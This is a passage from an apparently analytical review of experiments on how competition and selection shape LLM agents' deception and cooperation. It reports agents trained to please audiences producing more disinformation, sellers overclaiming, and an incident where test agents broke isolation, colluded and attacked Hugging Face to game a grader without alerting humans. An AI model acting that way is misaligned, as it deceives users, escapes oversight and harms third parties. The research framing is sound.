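Ying and colleagues have some evidence that deception transfers better than honesty. They tested strategies revised in one scenario on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine with the deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won in only 67% with the honesty-guided one. Qwen's results differ by about three scenarios, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

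The contest's design also favours deception. In the example, neither bidder can meet all of the client's requirements, and the client is instructed to consider whether each bidder "explicitly" promised to meet them. The client never learns that the website was a week late and never hires anyone twice. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the arena leaves out long-term reputation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, future dealings made cooperation stable, so the result may hold for one-off contracts but not for regular suppliers.

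### Training on what an audience prefers

In a third experiment, competition changed the models rather than their instructions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that audiences would prefer.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with short biographies, each read both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of the two messages. Training made one pass through 1,024 items per task. The prompts told the model to stay faithful to the source.

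According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The sales and election figures pair gains with harms from different models or training methods. For example, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama trained without text feedback, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, not 14.0%. The harms are also relative increases, often from a low base. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same model, and includes only models trained with text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the original 55% of the time.

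| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harmful behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
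| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra deceptive pitches per thousand. Qwen's disinformation increased much more, from 17 posts in the test set to roughly 49. But Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, while its posts became more popular.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a message contained any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78. That error is serious in a news post, but it could come from carelessness as easily as from a strategy to please readers.

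El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. Training again made the models more popular. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The results on populism and misrepresentation therefore look fairly robust, while the others depend on the audience.

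They also showed some of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness is real, but it doesn't show how people would react to discovering a false claim. The simulated customers had to pick one of two pitches, whereas real customers can refuse both. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated users with real purchase outcomes, suggests that this is a common weakness of simulated audiences.

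### One round of training and a long-run tendency

El and Zou measured the effect of a single round, so even if all their figures are accurate, any estimate for twenty rounds depends on an assumption that the data can't test. For example, if Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60% in the first round, the data wouldn't show how it would change in later rounds.

| If each later round ... | Rate after 20 rounds |
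|---|---|
| multiplies the rate by the same factor | 31% |
| adds the same number of points | 8.7% |
| has no further effect | 2.6% |

The rate could also fall if developers noticed the problem or audiences learned to distrust the style. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

There doesn't yet seem to be an independent replication. The closest contrary evidence is a customer-service test described in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). An agent first has to show that it knows a customer is owed something, such as a refund, and then deals with that customer under a private business objective that favours refusing. Training agents to serve the business did not raise the rate of lying beyond noise, and training them to be honest lowered it.

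The two results don't directly contradict each other, because denying a known entitlement is a more blatant lie than calling a watch case "silicone" without evidence, and a model might start doing the second without doing the first. But together they suggest that commercial training doesn't reliably increase every kind of deception.

When El and Zou tried to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models, the company's system rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A developer can control copying by refusing such training for a model it hosts, but it can't do this for the open models in the main experiment.

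### Same rules, different models

An older experiment shows how much can depend on the model. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which they met in pairs each round. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give part of its resources to the other, who received twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met again with their roles reversed, so a donor could benefit only through its reputation. Before deciding, the donor saw how the recipient had treated its previous partner and how that partner had behaved before that.

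After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model. Unlike the agents in Pilgrim's markets, these knew that only the best-performing half would survive.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average. In the best run, donations rose by about 4% per generation. GPT-4o groups became less cooperative, with average resources falling in all five runs, although the absolute change was tiny. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. All three models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about their successors. Identical rules produced opposite trends in different models, so knowing the payoffs isn't enough to predict whether cooperation will rise or fall.

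Outcomes also differed between runs of the same model. In the three Claude runs where cooperation took off, agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a group inevitably ends in mutual defection. This pattern would fit a game with two basins of attraction, but five runs can't establish it. Even if the starting level made no difference, the three successful runs would have the three highest starting levels by chance one time in ten.

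It's unclear how much of the trend was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes raise the possibility that such mutation bias contributed, and they had no neutral control to rule it out. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents survived in six generations, compared with two for GPT-4o, so selection probably played some part.

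The differences grew when donors could punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's groups mostly did better with this option and used it in 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's groups punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Newer models differ just as much. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. A seller agent wrote each tool's description, and buyer agents chose tools from the descriptions alone. The sellers' only instruction was to get selected more often. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which descriptions were true.

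Sellers running on all five models eventually claimed more than their tools could deliver. For four of the models, the final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence, and buyers did about as well as before. Descriptions by Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers on Amazon averaged 4.7 such claims. These sellers copied the wording of their most popular competitors until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and chose largely by position in the list. Buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

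No seller in this market went bankrupt or was copied, but phrases spread because they seemed to work. The experiment is probably the best evidence so far that ordinary competition can produce deception without any instruction to deceive. It also shows that the amount of deception depends heavily on the model, so a developer could learn a lot by testing a model as a seller before release.

### How far the four designs reach

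The four main experiments differ in what they count as competition:

| Study | What varied | What carried over | What decided success | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Rewritten prompts of profitable agents | Fines or token costs | 25 rounds |
| Ying and colleagues | One bidder's strategy | The bidder's own rewrite | The client's choice, without removing losers | One rewrite |
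| El and Zou | Messages from one model | Weights trained on preferred messages | A simulated audience | One pass through the data |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies for giving | Advice from the richer half | Resources after 12 rounds | Ten generations |

These experiments show that competition can change behaviour quickly, sometimes in ways nobody asked for. The changes occurred in prompts, strategies and trained weights, so they don't depend on one mechanism. A developer shouldn't wait for a long evolutionary process before checking for them.

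The four experiments give much less support to the claim that deceptive systems prevail in the long run. None followed a population until it stopped changing, and none introduced a few honest agents into an established population of deceivers to see whether they would spread. Harris's theorem assumes that deception raises fitness, and only Ying's experiment and El and Zou's bear on that assumption. In both, customers couldn't find out that they had been deceived.

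Early trends may also reverse. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports on 20 runs in which agents ran competing businesses and could email each other. About one email in eight was misaligned, usually because it contained false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email when they were short of stock or had just received one. These emails became rarer as the runs went on, so a study that stopped early would have overestimated the problem.

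Longer experiments needn't be expensive, since one of Vallinder and Hughes's ten-generation runs with Claude cost about ten dollars. For a few thousand dollars, someone could start hundreds of runs from different starting points, continue each until behaviour levelled off, and then test whether a few agents with another strategy could invade.

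## Equilibria computed from how language models play

Instead of waiting for a population of agents to settle, researchers can calculate where it would settle. Several recent studies do this in roughly the same way:

1. Choose a few types of agent, such as different models, or one model with different instructions.
2. Have each type play a game many times against every type, including itself.
3. Average the payoffs into a table.
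4. Put the table into the replicator dynamics, or a similar model of selection, and see which types survive.

The method is older than language models. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace its first explicit defence to a 2002 paper by William Walsh and colleagues, who studied automated pricing and bidding. Wellman et al. warn that the estimated game can differ from the real one because the simulation is approximate, covers only some of the possible strategies, and yields noisy payoffs.

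Language models take part only in the games. Nobody copies or removes an agent in the last step, so the calculation relies on assumptions that the games don't test:

- Each type goes on behaving as it did in the recorded games, even after the population around it has changed.
- Agents meet at random.
- Points turn into copies.
- No new type appears after the start.

Boudry and Friederich would object most to the assumption that agents that score more points get copied more, because a developer can withdraw a deceptive agent no matter how well it scores.

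### Agents that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used the method to study whether deception wins in the long run. They argue that if it does, deployed agents might drift towards exploitation whatever goals they started with. In their experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs that played on its behalf. Each pair of agents met ten times, and an agent could read the program its opponent had just used before writing a new one.

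The instructions defined three types of agent. Plain agents maximised their score, cooperative agents did so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and deceptive agents could use tricks such as misleading code. The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses two points if the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

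In the Coin Game, every mixed population ended up with only plain agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable. So the prediction about deceptive agents depends on the game, even when the model and its instructions stay the same.

The Coin Game result is only partly reassuring, because the calculation predicts that feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead, will disappear, but not that exploitation will. When GPT-4o classified the programs, only the deceptive agents regularly wrote feints, but the plain agents also tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' programs.

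### Honest messages and a gap of 0.01

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested whether communication makes agents more or less vulnerable to deceivers. They gave a small open model, Gemma-3-12B, one of three personas. The neutral persona had no special instructions, the benevolent one told the agent to value the other player's payoff as much as its own, and the deceptive one allowed it to mislead if that served it. Each pairing played 30-round repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 15 with messages and 15 without. One action in ten flipped by accident, so an agent couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

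To see how much the results depended on luck, the researchers resampled the recorded games 2,000 times and recalculated the outcome for each resulting matrix. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the matrices and an all-deceptive one in 26%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some matrices had two stable outcomes. With messages, the dynamics led to an all-benevolent population in 70% of matrices, and deception died out.

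Messages helped because honest agents could explain an accident and return to cooperation. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, so their partners learned to ignore them.

The paper prints one payoff matrix without saying which condition it describes. It must be the one with messages, because benevolent agents earn the most against every type of partner, whereas without messages the neutral population was usually stable. The entries are points per round for the agent in the left column:

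| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents earn at least 0.10 less than each of the other two types against every partner. They are strictly dominated, so by Akin's result they die out from any starting mix that contains all three types.

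The outcome between the other two types is much less certain. Benevolent agents can invade a neutral population only because they earn 2.34 there while the residents earn 2.33. If neutral agents earned 2.35 with each other, a neutral population would also be stable and could resist benevolent newcomers that made up less than a seventh of the population. Neutral agents played each other for 450 rounds, so changing about three rounds from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would close the gap.

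A gap this small also changes the population slowly. Starting from 1% of an otherwise neutral population, benevolent agents would need about 390 units of time to reach 99%, compared with 6.55 for defectors in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs.

Calling the winning agents "benevolent" is also misleading, because even with messages they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. They earn 1.90 with each other, compared with 2.33 for neutral agents, so the predicted takeover would leave everyone worse off.

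The length of the games may also have hurt the deceivers. According to the prompt, each round had a 70% chance of leading to another, which implies about three rounds on average, but every game ran for 30. A deceiver's early gains count for much less over 30 rounds than over three.

In a four-player game about a shared resource, messages had the opposite effect. Each agent could harvest apples or clean up pollution, and everyone benefited from the cleaning. Messages raised the earnings of a lone deceptive agent from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered those of its three benevolent companions from 2.14 to 1.38 each. The deceiver could promise to clean, harvest instead, and still benefit from the others' work. In the prisoner's dilemma, a betrayed partner can stop cooperating with the deceiver, but here the cleaners couldn't exclude anyone. Honest communication therefore defends against deception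 mainly where agents can refuse to deal with a deceiver.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by ten, from 2, 6 and 10 years to 20, 60 and 100, changes only the speed of the replicator dynamics. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models also play such versions the same way. The experiment ran 10,000 pairings of ten rounds each, using five models, five languages and ten payoff scales, from a hundredth to a thousand times the original penalties. Each model played only against itself.

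| Model | Cooperation at its least cooperative scale | Cooperation at its most cooperative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Every model's behaviour changed by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Averaging the five models hides much of these changes. The pooled cooperation rate varies by only 15 percentage points across scales, because six of the ten pairs of models have negatively correlated trends.

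*Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) had already found that models defected together much less often when the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma changed in ways that kept the same equilibrium. This is a serious problem for the matrix method because a matrix measured at one payoff scale may predict a different winner from one measured at another.

Han and colleagues also compared the language models with an evolutionary baseline, a finite population whose members imitate each other. Larger payoffs make selection stronger in such a population. Under their imitation rule, an agent has about a 60% chance of copying a partner who is 4 points better off, and a 98% chance if all payoffs are ten times as large. The baseline therefore predicts more defection as payoffs grow, in all 80 parameter settings they tried. When penalties are at least a quarter of their original size, Always Defect makes up between 45%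 and 100% of the baseline population, but only 26% to 31% of the language models' games resembled that strategy.

When results from all the models are pooled, defection of this kind became less common as payoffs grew, mainly because of GPT and Grok. The baseline is therefore a poor description of how these models play today, but the result doesn't refute the evolutionary prediction. As Han and colleagues point out, the baseline describes selection among four rules, whereas the models faced no selection. Defection might still spread if developers started copying whichever agents scored best.

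When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish than if it described them as cooperative. Qwen and Grok did this at every scale, and for Qwen the difference was 91 percentage points at the smallest scales. In a calculation with "selfish" and "cooperative" Qwen agents as its types, the "selfish" type could therefore win while the population became more cooperative. Such a matrix should describe each type by its behavior rather than its prompt.

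### How long the game lasts

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied how likely the agents were to meet again. Their main tournaments began with 24 agents, with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored above average could gain copies and those below average could lose them. Unlike the calculations described so far, the tournaments let the models play again in each new population.

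With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini as the two models, the results were:

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 16 | 0 |

The last row fits the theory well. The chance of another round was one quarter, below the one half that Tit-for-Tat needs, and Gemini cooperated only 2% of the time in that tournament. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and disappeared by the third phase.

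Their average scores over the tournament were nevertheless close, at 2.207 points per move for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini's average probably looks low because it includes later phases, when Gemini mostly played other defectors.

In the 25% tournament, no strategy gained or lost a single copy, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as a stable equilibrium. But their update rule multiplies a strategy's copies by the square of its relative score, then rounds to a whole number. A strategy with two copies therefore stays at two if it scores between about 87% and 112% of the average. In a large population, a strategy scoring 10% above average would grow by 21% per phase, but in this one it would never grow. Rounding could therefore easily explain the lack of change. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once, and both models are now old. This makes the tournaments better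 evidence that match length matters than that one company's models are more ruthless.

### Mistakes, prompts and the program that translates them

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared four newer models using a method Willis and colleagues developed in 2025. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain English and then turned them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. In a simulated population of 12 agents, those with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent, until only one type was left. If all types did equally well, each type's probability of taking over would equal its starting share.

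The table shows how often aggressive agents took over, for two of the models. "Revised" means the model criticised and rewrote its strategies before they played, and "mistakes" means each action had a 10% chance of flipping.

| | Equal start | Equal start, mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If types did equally well** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
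| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised** | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini, revised** | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

From an equal start without mistakes, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies led in the other two. With an aggressive majority and mistakes, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They started with two thirds of the population, and only two of the twelve combinations clearly exceeded 67%, so in most cases aggression won because it was already common.

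Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the strongest predictor of the outcome, but the two Google models differed considerably from each other. Revising Claude's strategies also raised aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% when aggressive agents began as the majority. A developer who asked for better strategies could therefore get a more aggressive population without meaning to.

Each model had translated its own strategies into code, so differences in coding skill could look like differences in temperament. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a study of four Chinese models, therefore used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the strategies. With the standard prompt, an equal start and no mistakes, aggressive agents took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 in between.

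Then Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model retranslate about a tenth of the strategies. The most common outcome changed in five of the twelve combinations, always between cooperative and neutral. These two types cooperate almost perfectly with each other, so selection barely distinguishes them and small changes can decide which one is more common. Aggression was never the most common outcome with either translator, so that result is much more reliable than any claim about which peaceful type prevails.

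The kind of selection may also matter. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues later simulated hundreds of agents whose strategies spread by cultural evolution and found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

### What a computed winner can support

A computed equilibrium can refute a universal claim by counterexample. The prisoner's dilemma with messages refutes the claim that deception wins whenever agents compete, and the shared-resource game refutes the claim that open communication always protects honest agents.

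The method is also useful for comparing rules. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas, and all defected when they played only once. The researchers then added ways to sustain cooperation, such as binding contracts about payments and a mediator that could choose actions for the players. Contracts and mediators sustained cooperation best, and running the replicator dynamics on the results raised cooperation further. A regulator deciding whether to require enforceable contracts between agents mainly needs to know whether selection would raise or lower cooperation under each rule, which requires less precision than forecasting the final population.

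Forecasts are harder to justify, even with good data. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that if every estimated payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, then at an equilibrium of the estimated game, nobody could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ in the real game by switching strategies. If the payoffs in Tirapongprasert's matrix are accurate to within 0.05, nobody in an all-benevolent population could gain more than 0.10 by switching. But in the printed matrix, switching gains only 0.01 in an all-neutral population, so the guarantee is too loose to establish which of the two populations to expect.

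Safety arguments often concern the worst stable outcome, which is even harder to estimate. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that even when every payoff estimate is good, the worst equilibrium of the estimated game can be far better or worse than that of the real game. In the printed matrix, an all-deceptive population isn't stable, but it would be if deceptive agents earned 0.12 more with each other and benevolent agents earned 0.12 less against deceptive ones. The resampling suggests that luck in the recorded games is unlikely to explain why this population appears unstable, but a new prompt or payoff scale could change behaviour much more than luck does.

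Researchers could check for this with little effort by repeating the calculation with different wording, payoff scales and match lengths. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks, and its example varies the agents' personas, instructions and memory format while keeping the prisoner's dilemma fixed. Researchers should also add new types, especially deceivers that a capable model has designed to beat the current winner.

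Even a result that passes all these checks wouldn't show that people copy high-scoring agents. An agent marketplace could test that by giving its agents the same games and recording which ones are used more over the following months. If the agents that win by deceiving also gain customers, the computed equilibrium would be a reason for concern about that market, but if they lose customers, it would be little help in predicting which agents will spread there.

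## Harm that comes before any equilibrium

Even a correct forecast of which agents will spread can be a poor guide to danger, because serious harm may happen while they are still spreading. A *transient* is what a system does before it settles, if it ever does. Long-run reasoning leaves out transients, so it can make a dangerous situation look safe.

Suppose a population of AI agents is heading for an honest equilibrium, but each round before it gets there carries a chance $h$ of a disaster that nobody can reverse. If it takes $T$ rounds to settle, then

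$$P(\text{disaster before settling}) = 1-(1-h)^T$$

With $h$ at 1%, the probability is 18% if settling takes 20 rounds and 87% if it takes 200. Slow selection is therefore dangerous when the equilibrium is good but the path to it is harmful, though it is reassuring when the equilibrium itself is bad.

Long-run averages don't help either, because an average over unlimited time gives no weight to any finite period. The average can be good even if a patient has died or a company's data has leaked, and neither harm can be undone.

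### A lake that runs out of fish

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of language-model agents fishing in a shared lake. In each round, the agents decided how hard to fish, used up a fixed amount of food, and could give up some of their own resources to punish one another. They saw how some of the others were doing and voted on a rule for the group. Nobody told them how their catch would affect the lake.

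If $R$ fish are left after a round's catch, the stock grows by $rR(1-R/K)$ before the next round, where $K$ is the most the lake can hold. As a simplified example, suppose the lake starts full with 100 fish, $r$ is 0.2, and the group catches 10 fish per round. The stock grows by at most 5 fish per round, so the lake is empty in round 16 if the group continues at this rate. If the group limits its catch to 4 from round 12, when about 36 fish are left, the stock recovers. If it adopts the limit one round later, when about 30 fish are left, the stock keeps shrinking, even though a catch of 4 per round is sustainable from a larger stock.

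Gupta and colleagues stopped each run after 50 rounds because most groups in preliminary tests had collapsed by then. When fish regrew slowly, groups running on smaller models overfished early and the stock crashed, whether the agents started out altruistic or selfish. When fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. A group also counted as collapsed once any agent starved, so some altruistic groups collapsed because they fished too little.

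Groups survived for 16 rounds on average when agents could neither vote nor see each other's results, 18 when they could only see results, and 27 when they could only vote. Seeing results probably helped so little because agents imitated whoever had recently caught the most, before the damage to the lake was apparent. Imitating successful neighbours also drives the replicator dynamics, so the process that is supposed to lead a population to its equilibrium can destroy the resource the population lives on. The exact survival times matter less than this mechanism, because each condition had only ten runs and the models are now old.

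### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much more serious case happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report states that they obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

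The agents seem to have been trying mainly to get a passing score. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be solved as intended, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that a grader would also check how they had got them. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, but didn't check the classifications in detail. It found that 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%, which also suggests that difficult tasks drove the behaviour.

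Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. This resembles the loyalty among copies that Hendrycks expects from kin selection, but there is no evidence that kin selection produced it.

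The attack didn't require selection among the agents. OpenAI wasn't copying the successful ones or removing the others, and the attack ended only five days after the first message on the main board. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, most within hours of one agent's discovery. Some habits did spread by imitation. For example, two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, and others copied the second one. But the attack was under way long before such habits could have gone through many generations.

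Selection may have mattered earlier, during training. Agents had been leaving each other messages in training runs since May, and OpenAI trained the unreleased model behind most of the attack during that period. The software developer Willison (2026) suspects that this training was key to what went wrong, because it rewards verifiable results. According to OODA Loop's *What Happened*, models in training shared ways to cheat and "were trained on that basis". That would be selection only in the loose sense that applies to training a single model. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

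The timing at least fits the idea that harm can come before any equilibrium. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the compromised service and erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had built a new message board by July 8. They can't have learned to do this from the old messages, so they either reinvented the idea or had acquired the tendency in training.

OpenAI also had chances to intervene. On June 27 its staff traced suspicious activity to agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI didn't notice the July activity until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI controlled every copy of the model throughout, so the incident is weak evidence against Boudry's claim that AI systems are domesticated. But control over copying does little to prevent harm that happens within a single generation.

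### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Harm can also appear as soon as someone puts several well-behaved agents together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team consisted of a manager, who divided up the work, and eight programmers.

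The instructions set two goals that could not both be met, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

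Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did, missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to trade off views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's general ability or from a team's results on another task.

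Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer looked after its own part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, and fix it. The table shows how many more sepsis cases other arrangements caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after the researchers statistically controlled for testing, noticing and fixing.

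| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having a safety lead seems to have helped mainly by getting someone to test the program and fix it. The written specification apparently helped by making every agent more cautious. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

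This analysis is correlational, and it explains the gap in the news task less well. An independent ethics lead also helped in a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, but the gap was clearest for Opus 4.1, the oldest model.

These agents had the same goals, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. In its 77 scenarios, people shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The study compared one agent serving everyone with one agent per person, where the agents could message each other. The table gives results for two of the five models. For the computing budget and code queue, the score is the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it is how often both the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient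 got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team of agents did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as a request to eat early because of medication.

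With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In group orders and bookings, over half of the runs with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 teams included an unsupported claim about a person, according to an AI judge that the researchers hadn't checked against human judgement. So such claims can be common even when competition hasn't selected for them.

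No single remedy worked everywhere. A lead agent helped with the computing budget but barely helped with group orders, where agents often paid before they had read the others' messages. When agents were blocked from paying until they had read them, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's team score from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. An operator can make these ordinary design fixes before deployment without knowing what the agents would evolve into.

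### How long pricing algorithms take to collude

Economists have studied the timing of harm most closely in pricing algorithms. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms whose algorithms learned by trial and error. The algorithms learned to keep prices high without being told to collude or being able to communicate. If one firm undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually raised prices again.

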